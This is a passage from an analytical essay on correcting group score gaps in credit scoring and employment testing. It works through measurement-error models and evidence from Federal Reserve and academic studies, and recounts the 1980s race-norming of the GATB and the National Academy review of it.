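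The estimates are too low, on average, for people in B who are better than their group's average. Take two people whose true creditworthiness is 680, one in each group. Over repeated draws of the noise, their raw scores both average 680, but their estimates average 687.2 and 665.6. Aigner and Cain accept that this inequality is "profoundly disturbing", but take some comfort that it shrinks as employers learn more about each worker. If better data cut the noise from 30 points to 10, the difference would fall from 21.6 points to about 3.5. One argument for race-norming also starts by comparing people who would perform equally well.

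A lender that ignores group treats these two people alike on average, but its score understates the risk of default in B. The Federal Reserve Board found this pattern for black borrowers. A real gap combined with a noisy score would produce it, but so would other causes, such as more expensive loans or less family wealth to fall back on after borrowing.

A real gap can be the result of discrimination. In a model by Coate and Loury that Onuchic describes, two groups start out identical, but employers expect fewer members of one group to have trained for skilled work. They trust that group's test results less, so its members gain less from training, fewer of them train, and the employers' expectation comes true. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) separates disparities caused by how people's abilities are measured from those caused by unequal chances to develop them. Centring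 corrects the first kind, but in the second the person's chance of repaying today really is lower, even if the reason is unjust.

This model may not suit credit, because it treats the score as a raw measurement, like an exam mark. Builders fit credit scores to past defaults, so a score may already allow for its own noise. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) analyses lending with a score that is an accurate prediction in every group. The score is then the best estimate of someone's creditworthiness, and knowing the person's group doesn't improve it. Each group's average score also equals its average creditworthiness, so any gap between groups is real and centring can only add error. A lender using a single cutoff still approves creditworthy people in the lower-scoring group less often than creditworthy people in the other, even without knowing anyone's group.

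### When the error is not the same for everyone

Centring can also fail when the whole gap is error, because it moves every member of a group by the same amount. Suppose both groups truly average 700, but half of B's members rent and their scores are 120 points too low because their rent payments go unrecorded. The other half have accurate scores, so B's observed average is 640. Centring raises everyone in B by 60 points relative to A, which leaves the renters 60 points too low and puts the others 60 points too high. Renters in A whose payments also go unrecorded fall further behind everyone in B.

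American credit data seem to have errors that are uneven in this way. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that widely used credit scores are noisier indicators of default risk for historically under-served groups, mainly because of the underlying data, such as thin credit files. According to an account of the study by Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI, the problem was worst for people with thin files and one or two blemishes. Minority and low-income borrowers are more likely to have such files, but many don't. Blattner and Nelson also tried models tuned specifically to these borrowers, but the scores were still less accurate, since a separate formula for a group can't supply information missing from its members' files.

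### Unequal noise

When one group's scores are noisier, a given distance from the average is weaker evidence of a true difference in that group. Suppose A and B both truly average 700 with no shift, but the noise has a standard deviation of 30 in A and 60 in B. The averages are equal, so centring changes nothing. B's reliability is 0.31, compared with 0.64 for A. At a score of 750, the best estimate is 732 for someone in A and about 715 for someone in B. At 650, the estimates are 668 and about 685. Treating equal scores the same in both groups therefore overrates B's high scorers and underrates its low scorers.

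The effect on approvals depends on how the lender uses the scores. In the table, the groups are the same size and every rule approves the same number of people, about a fifth of all applicants.

| Rule | Share of A approved | Share of B approved | Average true creditworthiness of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone, 750 | 15.9% | 24.4% | 736.5 |
| Equal approval rates | 20.1% | 20.1% | 737.8 |
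| Highest best estimates | 24.4% | 15.9% | 738.3 |

With a single cutoff, the group with noisier scores does better because more of its members score high by luck. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* that equalising selection rates then always raises the average quality of the people selected, provided the groups are equal in true quality and the selector had been ignoring group membership. Here, equal approval rates improve accuracy but centring the scores does not. Standardising the scores within each group would equalise the rates.

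The lender can do slightly better by using the best estimates, but this reverses who benefits. Estimates for B now cluster around 700, so few are high enough. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) study this problem in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, for a college that admits fewer than half its applicants. If the college knows the measurement shift for each group, it can cancel the shift completely, but it can't cancel unequal noise, even when it knows exactly how large the noise is. Strong students from the noisier group are less likely to be admitted than equally strong students from the other group, because the college can't pick them out. A single cutoff on a score that is already an accurate prediction has the same effect, since such a score is the best estimate.

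The lower-scoring group doesn't always have the noisier scores. Aigner and Cain cite evidence from the early 1970s that the SAT, an American college admissions test, predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students. But Garg and colleagues quote a University of California task force that in 2020 found test scores more predictive for under-represented groups. So a lender or college would have to measure how reliable the scores are for each group in its own data. The group that each rule favors also switches if the lender or college accepts more than half of its applicants.

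Noise can also cause a real gap later. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills before employers test them. Investment is proportional to the reliability of the test, because workers have less reason to acquire skills that employers can barely detect. With reliabilities of 0.64 for A and 0.31 for B, members of B would invest less than half as much as members of A. Even if the groups started with equal talent, the noise would lead to a real difference in skill, which centring would then hide.

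### Different slopes

An error may grow with the person's true ability or creditworthiness. Suppose, ignoring noise, that everyone in B gets a score equal to 90 percent of their true value. B's true average of 700 then appears as 630. Someone whose true value is 800 scores 720, and someone at 600 scores 540. Adding 70 points to every score restores the average, but it leaves the first person 10 points too low, at 790, and puts the second 10 points too high, at 610. The second person may then get a loan ahead of a slightly better applicant in A. Dividing B's scores by 0.9 instead corrects every score.

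*Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions* (2020) found that an error of this form fits real school data well. The researchers looked for the distortion that would make other students' scores look most like those of disadvantaged students. Multiplying the scores by a constant worked well, and the best-fitting amount of added noise was zero. But the exercise assumes that the two groups have the same underlying ability, so a good fit can't show that the gap is an error, only what form the error would take if it were one.

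### Averages from the wrong people or the wrong year

A lender usually finds it most convenient to calculate the group averages from its own customers. Suppose it approved all of them with a raw cutoff of 680. Its customers then average about 728 in A and 708 in B, a gap of 20 points instead of 60, because only the top fifth of B were approved. If the whole 60 points was measurement error, subtracting these averages still leaves every new applicant from B 40 points too low relative to applicants from A.

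Applicants may also differ from the population. If only the most creditworthy members of B apply, their higher average partly offsets the shift. Centring on applicants' averages then removes too little of the shift, because it also subtracts these applicants' advantage over the rest of their group. Small samples can make the correction too large or too small. With a standard deviation of 50 points, an average based on 25 people has a standard error of 10 points, and any error in that average affects every score in the group.

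Even a correct average can go out of date. Suppose the credit agencies start recording rent, which cuts B's measurement shift from 60 points to 20. A lender that keeps using the old averages overrates everyone in B by 40 points, at the expense of applicants in A. Frequent updates would fix this, but they would also cancel out real changes in creditworthiness. If a factory closes and B's true creditworthiness falls by 20 points, a lender that updates its averages adds those 20 points back. B's applicants still get loans, but more of them default, which harms both them and the lender.

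### People in several groups

Everyone belongs to several groups at once, and centring on each trait separately can miss the people whom the error affects. Suppose everyone truly averages 700, there are equal numbers of men and women in A and B, and the score understates only the women in B, by 60 points. B's average is then 30 points below A's, and the women's average is 30 points below the men's. To close both gaps, a lender adds 15 points for being in B and 15 for being a woman, and subtracts 15 for being in A and 15 for being a man. The four averages become

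- men in A: 670
- women in A: 700
- men in B: 700
- women in B: 670

The race and sex gaps have disappeared, but women in B remain 30 points below women in A and men in B. Those two groups have gained an advantage over men in A, though neither had been underrated. The lender could centre each of the four groups separately, but with more traits the groups soon become too small. Four traits with five categories each make 625 groups, so a sample of 10,000 people would average 16 people per group, with a standard error of about 12 points.

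### Conditions for accurate centring

Centring ranks people from different groups accurately if all of these conditions hold:

- The groups have the same true average, so the whole gap is measurement error.
- The error moves every member of a group by the same number of points.
- The score is equally reliable in each group.
- The averages come from a large, recent sample of the same kind of people as those the lender is scoring.
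- The groups are defined finely enough to separate people whose scores have different errors.

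## Testing for measurement error in credit scores

A lender can't tell from scores alone how much of a gap between groups is error, but it can compare the scores with borrowers' later repayment. If members of one group repay more often than other people with the same score, their scores are too low. Researchers developed such tests for college admissions and hiring, and economists have since applied them to the credit records of millions of people.

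### Comparing prediction lines

In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1968) considered a test biased if its predictions for one group are consistently too high or too low. To check for this, a researcher collects scores and later outcomes, fits a separate regression line for each group and compares the lines. If the lines coincide, the same score goes with the same expected outcome in both groups. If the lines are parallel but one group's is higher, a single formula for everyone will predict outcomes that are too low for that group at every score. If the slopes differ, the size of the error depends on the score.

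Cleary compared admission test scores with the grades of black and white students at three American colleges. At two of them, the regression lines for predicting grades from test scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. At the third, a single line fitted to both groups predicted higher grades for black students than they earned.

Under the measurement model in the previous section, the height of B's line above A's is

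reliability × (observed gap) − (real gap)

The table applies this to groups A and B, with their observed gap of 60 points and reliability of 0.64.

| Real part of the gap | Measurement shift | Height of B's line above A's |
|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 0 | −21.6 |
| 38.4 points | 21.6 | 0 |
| 30 points | 30 | +8.4 |
| None | 60 | +38.4 |

In the second row the lines coincide, although the score understates everyone in B by 21.6 points. The shift makes B's members better risks than their scores suggest, while the noise and the real gap together make them worse risks, and the two effects cancel. Equal lines therefore show that a score predicts without favouring either group, but they don't show that it measures both groups correctly. Solving for the shift gives

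measurement shift = (height of B's line above A's) + (1 − reliability) × (observed gap)

To use this formula, a researcher must know the reliability and trust the recorded outcome. If the score is already adjusted for its own noise, as a well-fitted credit score may be, the last term is zero and the difference between the lines equals the shift.

Centring is accurate only if the whole gap is error, as in the last row, so a higher line for B isn't enough to justify it.

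### Default rates at the same credit score

Default is a yes-or-no outcome, so researchers usually compare default rates at each score instead of fitting straight lines. The Federal Reserve did this for its 2007 report, after converting scores to ranks from 0 to 100, with 50 as the median. On a score from the credit bureau TransUnion, non-Hispanic white Americans averaged 54.0 and black Americans 25.6. Over the next 18 months, 65.9 percent of black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on an account or had a similar problem, such as a new debt in collection. The predicted rate, based on how the whole population performed at the same scores, was 60.3 percent. On newly opened accounts, the actual rate was 21.7 percent and the predicted rate was 18.3 percent. Recent immigrants had over 25 percent fewer bad accounts than predicted on one measure of new lending.

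Federal Reserve staff looked for other explanations of the 5.6-point difference for black borrowers. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood reduced the difference only to 4.7 points. In a separate analysis of new loans, the type of lender, the type of loan and the interest rate explained almost none of the differences by race. This is evidence against the idea that black borrowers default more at a given score because their loans are more expensive. However, the staff could estimate interest rates only for some kinds of loan.

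Recent data show a larger difference. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked the credit records of more than 25 million people to census and tax data. In 2020, the average VantageScore, a widely used credit score, was 719 for white Americans and 621 for black Americans. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of black, 47 percent of white and 39 percent of Asian borrowers fell seriously behind on payments in the following four years. At the same score, the rate was 54 percent for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth and 43 percent for those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

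In both datasets, the groups' recorded default rates differ by more than their scores imply. A real difference in risk combined with a noisy score would produce this pattern. Some measurement shift could also be present, as the formula above shows, but if the recorded defaults are right, it can't account for the whole gap in scores. Centring the 2020 scores would treat a black borrower at 621 and a white borrower at 719 as equal risks. But black borrowers fall behind more often than white borrowers even when both score 650, and default becomes rarer as scores rise, so the difference in risk between 621 and 719 must be larger still.

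Bakker and colleagues estimate that income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35 percent of the gaps in delinquency by race, parental income and hometown. They also found that, among children whose families moved, those who lived longer in places where people tended to repay fell behind on debt less often as adults, even when adult income was the same. So a difference in default can be real, and matter to a lender, even if it began long before the person applied for credit.

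VantageScore Solutions, the company behind the score, had reported in 2022 that the score showed no racial bias. The company inferred race from the racial make-up of people's ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced its result and traced the disagreement mainly to that method. As with the misclassified loan applicants earlier, wrong guesses mix the groups and make the difference between them look smaller. The Federal Reserve's estimates also shrank when its staff inferred race from the census block where people lived, with the black–white gap in average scores falling from 28.4 points to 15.1.

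Researchers can also reverse the comparison by checking whether people with the same later outcome had the same scores beforehand. Bakker and colleagues found that score gaps remained after they controlled for later delinquency. By this test, the scores seem to disadvantage black borrowers, whereas comparing people with equal scores suggests that black borrowers are favoured. The two definitions of bias give opposite results, according to the abstract of a 2025 version of *Credit Access in the United States*. But the same accurate score can produce both results. Some people who repay barely manage to, while others were never at risk. If one group has fewer people who were never at risk, its members who repaid will correctly have lower scores on average. A score gap among people who repaid is therefore weak evidence of a measurement shift.

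### Testing single questions and single features

A test can contain a question that one group finds harder for reasons unrelated to ability, such as an arithmetic problem about a sport that few of its members play. To find such questions, testers compare the groups' answers among people with the same total score. If 70 percent of group A but only 50 percent of group B answer a question correctly among people with the same total score, the question probably measures something besides the intended ability.

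This method can't detect an error that affects every question equally, because the total score contains the same error. If B's members lose two marks in each of five sections because of unfamiliar language, the tester will compare them with weaker members of A, and no section will stand out.

For credit scores, the closest equivalent is to check whether each feature keeps its weight in a model fitted to members of a single group. A feature that predicts default only because it is more common in a group that defaults more would lose its weight in such a model. The Federal Reserve's staff built their own scoring model and re-estimated it on samples limited to one race. Scores hardly changed, and the staff concluded that none of the model's features substituted for race to any substantial degree.

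Age gave a different result. When the staff re-estimated the model so that age could not influence it, scores fell for younger people and recent immigrants and rose for older people. They traced the change to the length of a person's credit history, which partly stood in for age. But the length of credit history also predicted default among people of the same age, so dropping it would have made the model less accurate.

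The result for race indicates that measurement error isn't distorting the weights, but the group averages could still be wrong. A measurement shift is the same for everyone in a group, so it doesn't affect the weights in a model fitted to that group alone. If the credit agencies missed everyone's rent payments in B, the features could keep the same weights within B, and only the model's starting value would change. As explained earlier, a model refitted on centred features has the same weights as one that controls for group. Controlling for race barely changed the Federal Reserve's model, which suggests that refitting it on centred features would do little, and that nearly all the change in people's scores would come from subtracting the averages.

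### When the recorded outcome is biased

Any test that compares scores with outcomes is reliable only if the outcomes are recorded correctly. Suppose 10 percent of people in each group fail to repay, but a phone company that serves mostly B wrongly reports another 5 percent of B's members as delinquent. A model trained on these records predicts a 15 percent risk for B, which matches the recorded rate, so the model passes. If the false reports lower everyone's score in B by the same amount, centring would correct the error, but the centred score would wrongly appear less accurate when checked against the records.

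The best-known real case comes from medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its outcome label was the cost of each patient's care, a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. The data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The score passed the usual test, because black and white patients with the same score had similar costs the following year.

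Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the score with a better measure, the number of chronic illnesses each patient had. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less per black patient than per white patient with the same number of illnesses, so a model that predicted cost underestimated black patients' need. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of automatically enrolled patients who were black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

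The most direct test for a measurement shift is to compare the score with a better outside measure. The researcher subtracts the average of the better measure from the average score in each group, and any difference between the two groups' results is the shift. It is hard to find a measure that doesn't share the score's error. Credit has no equivalent of a blood test, so researchers have instead changed the definition of default to see whether the results change.

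Bakker and colleagues found that unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills were the most common source of serious delinquencies among young adults, followed by medical bills. Missed payments on credit cards, car loans and mortgages were much less common. A car lender might reasonably doubt that an old unpaid phone bill helps predict whether someone will repay a car loan. When the Federal Reserve left out public records and non-loan debts in collection, the unexplained difference for black borrowers fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. Leaving out student loans also changed little. The higher default rate therefore doesn't depend on phone and medical bills, at least in data from 2003 and 2004. This check can't detect errors in the loan records, such as lenders reporting late payments more readily for some borrowers than for others.

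Blattner and Nelson looked for missing records instead. Minority and low-income borrowers may be more likely to use payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit agencies. Adding payday loans and defaults from a specialist agency did not narrow the gap in prediction accuracy between these borrowers and others.

### Borrowers whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and it often approves low scorers because something else about them looks promising. In the Federal Reserve's sample, only 17.9 percent of people in the bottom fifth of scores received new credit in the second half of 2003. About 16 percent of those accounts went bad by the end of 2004, and according to the report, the share would probably have been higher if lenders had approved more people in this range. If lenders screen one group's low scorers more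 strictly, that group's approved borrowers will look safer than its applicants are.

Comparing the overall default rates of approved borrowers causes a different problem. Suppose a lender knows everyone's risk of default exactly and approves anyone whose risk is below 10 percent. Half of the approved women have a 2 percent risk and half have an 8 percent risk, so 5 percent of them default. A quarter of the approved men have a 2 percent risk and the rest have an 8 percent risk, so 6.5 percent of them default. Women default less often even though the lender holds both sexes to the same standard. Economists call this inframarginality, because the averages include people who weren't close to the cutoff.

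Lenders may hold women to a higher standard than men, but this doesn't follow from the fact that women who get loans repay better on average. FinDev Gateway's *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024) makes that mistake. According to Altiorem's *Gender intentional credit scoring*, a summary of a guide for lenders, 6.4 percent of women and 8.1 percent of men who borrowed from TymeBank in South Africa became bad risks. By the guide's estimate, separate cutoffs could raise approvals from 79 to 83 percent while keeping the bad rate at 5 percent. To know whether that would work, a lender needs default rates for women and men with the same score, especially near the cutoff.

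Blattner and Nelson found two ways to learn about rejected applicants. They first looked at the applicants' other debts, since more than 90 percent of mortgage applicants had at least one other loan or credit card on file. Someone who was refused a mortgage may still default on a car loan, and among approved applicants, defaults on other debts were closely related to mortgage defaults.

They also studied people who barely qualified for a mortgage. American regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans and sees three extra defaults, the people it would otherwise have rejected default at a rate of 30 percent. For loans that replaced an existing mortgage, Blattner and Nelson estimated this rate at 6.9 percent for minority borrowers and 6.3 percent for others. Such similar rates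 suggest that the banks held both groups to about the same standard, but they don't show that the credit score was equally accurate for both, because banks also use other information.

Another way to avoid the problem is to compare profits across groups. If a lender judges risk correctly and charges accordingly, loans to every group should earn about the same return. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 through an American online platform. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent a year, but those to black borrowers earned 7.7 percent. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent and those to men 8.3 percent. By this measure, the platform charged black borrowers and men too little for their risk and women too much.

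The platform sought higher returns on riskier loans, which might have distorted the comparison. But its target returns for black borrowers and men were among the highest, so the low returns on their loans were not intentional. The platform didn't share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same features, without race or sex. This model underestimated the risk of black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. The researchers had to estimate each borrower's race and sex from names and other details, so the true differences may be larger or smaller.

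Centring would make both errors worse. The target returns show that the platform already rated black borrowers and men as riskier on average, but by less than the actual outcomes warranted. Equalising the averages would raise the scores of black borrowers, whose risk the model already underestimates, and lower the scores of women, whose risk it overestimates. Coots and colleagues found that adding race and sex to the model would correct these errors, but noted that American lending law forbids this. The correction would help women and hurt black borrowers, so a lender can't assume that using group information accurately will favour a disadvantaged group.

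### Noise in minority and low-income files

The average error for a group doesn't show how well a score separates good risks from bad ones within it. Blattner and Nelson used a panel of credit records for 50 million Americans to measure this by the area under the curve, the chance that a score ranks someone who repays above someone who defaults. By this measure, accuracy was 7 percent lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. In their model of mortgage lending, the standard deviation of the random error in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

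They also estimated that minority and low-income applicants had a higher average risk of default, so they found both noise and a real difference in risk. Their simulations show that these two together can make default rates differ between groups at the same score, even without any measurement shift. The evidence on mortgage applicants isn't settled. The 2021 version of the study found different default rates at the same score, but Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version as finding no such bias. Mortgage applicants may also differ from the general population, which would help explain why the results for all adults are clearer.

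Thin files are a large part of the problem. The area under the curve was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Differences in what the files contained, including past defaults and the mix of loans, explained about half of the gap in accuracy. Much of the rest came from people with no earlier default, whose first default was harder to predict if they were from a minority or had a low income. Blattner and Nelson suggest that these people's incomes may be less stable, so more of their defaults follow a shock that no credit file could predict.

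Separate models for these groups did little to help, because the same features predicted default in much the same way in every group. Blattner and Nelson found this by training several kinds of separate models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants.

A simulation gave minority applicants scores as precise as everyone else's and left their actual default risk unchanged. Their approval rate rose by 8 percentage points from about 35 percent, which closed roughly half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half the increase came from approving people whom banks had wrongly rejected. Centring could raise the approval rate by as much, but it would not improve predictions of which applicants would repay.

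### Trying separate cutoffs

A lower cutoff for a group with noisy scores lets in more people who will repay, but also more who won't. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, measured this trade-off for people in low- and moderate-income areas, where the median income is below 80 percent of the surrounding metropolitan area's. They trained models on American credit records and tested them on later years. They simulated a lender that chose the most profitable cutoff, assuming that it takes four good loans to make up for one default.

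With a single cutoff, the lender approved 91 percent of people who would repay in better-off areas but only 85 percent in poorer ones. Meursault and colleagues then lowered the cutoff only in poorer areas until the two rates were equal. Across all the test years, the share of people in poorer areas who got a loan and repaid rose from 58.6 to 68.2 percent, while the share who got a loan and defaulted rose from 2.3 to 4.1 percent. About 16 percent of the newly approved borrowers defaulted, compared with about 4 percent of those the lender would have approved anyway. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* explains that default can lead to aggressive debt collection, sometimes through the courts, and a lower credit score that makes it harder to borrow again.

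The cost to lenders is less clear. Meursault and colleagues put it at about 0.6 percent of simulated profit for their more advanced model. But the published shares imply 9.6 more good loans and 1.8 more defaults for every 100 people in poorer areas. If each default cancels out four good loans, the lender should gain slightly, not lose. The result depends heavily on that ratio, and the lender would lose money if each default canceled out six good loans.

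The paper also reports that a lender could make a net gain by replacing an older model with a more accurate one while introducing separate cutoffs. That gain comes from the better model, so a lender that had already adopted it would still bear the cost of the lower cutoff. The simulation also assumes that people would repay a new loan as reliably as their existing debts, although an extra loan may itself make repayment harder.

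Centring scores on group averages has the same effect as setting separate cutoffs that differ by the gap between those averages, but here repayment records determined the difference. A lender that aimed to approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group could therefore remove much less than the full gap in average scores, and it could measure the additional defaults at each step.

### Trying separate models for women and men

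Most trials of group-specific scoring outside the United States concern women, who often repay better than men but have less access to credit. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used public data from a global fintech lender to simulate the effects of different legal rules. Rules that prohibit using gender, like those in the United States, substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit. When the simulated lender could not use applicants' gender but estimated it from other data, discrimination fell and profit rose slightly.

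Some lenders could go further and fit a separate model for each sex. In Financial Alliance for Women's *Gender-Differentiated Credit Scoring*, Sean Higgins, an economist who has studied this approach, uses death rates to explain its advantage. Men's death rate rises sharply around the age of 20, much more than women's. A model that ignores sex can't capture this difference, and one that subtracts the same amount for women at every age matches their average death rate but not their rate at each age. Centring a credit score has the same weakness, because it can't account for a feature that predicts credit risk differently for women and men.

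*FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) used data from a delivery app in Mexico to predict who would repay a fintech lender. Using separate models for women and men made the allocation of credit fairer without substantially affecting accuracy. A USAID summary of related research (2024) also reports that separate models can expand women's access to credit without harming the lender's results. By contrast, Blattner and Nelson gained almost nothing from separate models for minority and low-income Americans. Separate models help only if the same information predicts default differently in each group, which may be true of women and men in one market but not of racial groups in another.

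Researchers have also designed a field experiment in the Dominican Republic, where lenders may legally use gender. Innovations for Poverty Action's *MIT Technology Review on IPA Study on Gender-Specific Credit Scoring* (2019) reported that 93 percent of women there scored higher with separate models than with one that grouped them with men. In the later interview with the Financial Alliance for Women, Higgins said that, in preliminary results, about 80 percent scored higher with separate models than with an equally sophisticated model that included gender as a feature. Some women scored lower in both comparisons, and a higher score helps a woman only if she can repay the resulting loan.

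J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model* describes an experiment that would test this directly. Women who apply to a large bank are scored by both a standard model and one trained only on women. The bank lends to women both models approve and turns down those both reject. When the models disagree, the researchers decide at random whether the woman gets access to credit. Six months later, they compare the women's work, assets, well-being and ability to cope with emergencies. This design avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because some women whom one model would have rejected receive loans anyway. The study recruited 1,928 applicants and had a timeline of 2018 to 2021, but J-PAL still lists its results as forthcoming.

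## The American employment test that was scored by race, 1981 to 1991

Most trials of group-specific credit scoring have been simulations. But in the 1980s, American employment offices adjusted real applicants' test scores by race, and a scientific committee then compared the scores with how well people did their jobs.

The test was the General Aptitude Test Battery, or GATB, which covers cognitive, perceptual and manual skills. The US Employment Service, a branch of the Labor Department, supplied it to the state-run offices that refer job seekers to employers. For decades the offices used it only for certain occupations, each with its own minimum scores. According to Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile magazine article, the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt then found a way to extend the results for 500 jobs to all 12,000 in the American economy. From 1981, the service encouraged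 states to use the test for any job and to refer the highest scorers first.

According to a 1991 notice reprinted in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999), about 30 states eventually took part, some in only one office, and no office relied on the test for most of its referrals. The state agencies tested about 600,000 applicants a year (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*).

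### How the offices converted the scores

On average, Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Employers whose tests screened out more minority applicants had to show that the tests were relevant to the job. Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), writes that the service feared this requirement would discourage employers from using the GATB, so it removed the gaps from the scores.

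An office combined each applicant's results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then converted each score into a percentile within one of three groups: "black", "Hispanic" and "other", which was mostly white and Asian applicants. In Job Family IV, a black applicant at the 70th percentile had a raw score of 283, and an "other" applicant at the 70th percentile had 327. The office treated the two as equal when it chose whom to refer. In Job Family I, which included many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. If the groups' scores have the same spread and shape, ranking people by these percentiles gives the same order as subtracting their group's average from each raw score and ranking the results.

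Employers received the percentiles without the raw scores or the applicants' groups. Applicants didn't know about the conversion either, and the test handout described their percentile as a comparison with test takers nationwide. Larry Holman, a supervisor who had lost his job when a factory closed, took the test in Virginia in 1989, and a company put his application aside because of his low scores. He didn't know that the office had ranked him only against white and Asian people. *Reason* suggests that his unadjusted scores might have earned him an interview.

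### The Justice Department's challenge

In November 1986, William Bradford Reynolds, who headed the Justice Department's civil rights division, told the employment service that its scoring was illegal. He argued that the government could prefer applicants by race only as a last resort, to remedy persistent discrimination by a specific employer. The employment offices were preferring applicants by race for every employer that used the system.

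Civil rights lawyers disagreed. According to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, they pointed out that an appeals court had let New York's prison service add 250 points to each minority candidate's score on a promotion exam. In that case, there was evidence that the written test underpredicted how well minority candidates would do the job. Nobody had yet established this for the GATB.

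The two departments agreed that the service would stop expanding the system until the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it. According to Uhalde, a Labor Department official, the department commissioned the review in 1987. The Academy's committee published its report, edited by Hartigan and Wigdor, in 1989.

### What supervisors' ratings showed

The committee analysed 72 studies of people who already had jobs, covering 6,290 black and 11,923 non-minority workers, with at least 50 from each group in every study. The studies usually measured job performance by a supervisor's rating, collected only for research. According to the National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, the average correlation between test score and rating was 0.12 for black workers and 0.19 for non-minority workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for black workers was 0.03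 or less, so the test was almost useless there for comparing black workers with each other.

The committee also compared the groups' prediction lines, as Cleary had done with college grades. The slopes differed significantly in 2 of the 72 studies, although small samples made differences hard to detect. In the other 70, the heights of the lines differed significantly in 26, and the non-minority line was higher in 25 of these. Across all the studies, the median difference in height was 0.235 standard deviations of the ratings.

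An employer using one formula for everyone would therefore slightly overpredict black workers' performance. The median overprediction was 0.05 standard deviations for black workers who scored one standard deviation below their group's average, and 0.18 for those who scored one standard deviation above it.

If the score gap had been entirely a measurement shift, supervisors would have rated black workers about 0.18 standard deviations higher than white workers with the same score (a correlation of 0.2 times a gap of 0.9 standard deviations). Supervisors instead rated them about 0.24 lower. The studies therefore did not support the assumption that makes centring accurate, but they couldn't rule out a smaller shift, because noise and a real difference can hide one.

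The supervisors' ratings might also have been biased. The whole score gap could be a measurement shift only if supervisors underrated black workers by about 0.4 standard deviations. The committee cited Kraiger and Ford (1985), who found signs that supervisors favoured workers of their own race. White supervisors rated the average white worker above 64 percent of black workers, and black supervisors rated the average black worker above 67 percent of white workers.

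Ford and colleagues (1986) compared ratings with objective records in 53 studies. The average correlation with race was 0.20 for ratings and 0.21 for objective measures. If the groups are the same size, either correlation means that their averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. On direct measures of work, such as output, accidents and customer complaints, the correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.22 for ratings of the same kind of performance. The ratings may therefore be somewhat biased, but bias probably doesn't explain the whole racial difference in ratings.

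### Two ways to read the carpenters' results

Despite this evidence, the committee recommended that the offices keep adjusting scores. It argued that a weak test screens out a larger share of the good workers in a lower-scoring group, even if the test predicts without bias.

The committee distinguished two standards of fairness. A test meets the first, fairness given the score, if people with the same score do equally well on the job whatever their group. This is Cleary's standard. A test meets the second, fairness given performance, if people who would do the job equally well have the same chance of passing whatever their group. The committee illustrated both with a study of 91 white and 45 black carpenters, using arbitrary cutoffs for passing the test and for doing well on the job.

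| Job performance | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

The columns show whether a test result means the same thing for both groups. Among carpenters who failed the test, 50 percent of the white carpenters (11 of 22) and 25 percent of the black carpenters (8 of 32) did well on the job. Among those who passed, 13 percent of the white carpenters and 38 percent of the black carpenters did poorly. By this standard, the test favoured black carpenters.

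Reading across the rows gives the opposite result. Among the good workers, 15 percent of white carpenters (11 of 71) had failed the test, compared with 50 percent of black carpenters (8 of 16). Among the poor workers, 45 percent of white carpenters and 17 percent of black carpenters had passed. An employer that hired only those who passed would have turned away half of the good black carpenters. The 50 percent figure is imprecise because each of the 16 carpenters counts for more than six percentage points.

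A test can meet both standards only if it predicts performance perfectly or if the groups have the same joint distribution of scores and performance. Otherwise the standards conflict, because the groups differ more in their scores on a weak test than in their performance. The committee estimated the GATB's validity (the correlation between score and job performance) at about 0.3 after correcting for errors in the ratings. If the test predicts without bias, groups whose average scores differ by one standard deviation will differ by only about 0.3 standard deviations in average performance.

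Suppose an employer hires the top 20 percent of white applicants and holds black applicants to the same standard. It would hire about 13 percent of the black applicants if it could observe future performance directly, but about 3 percent if it had to rely on test scores.

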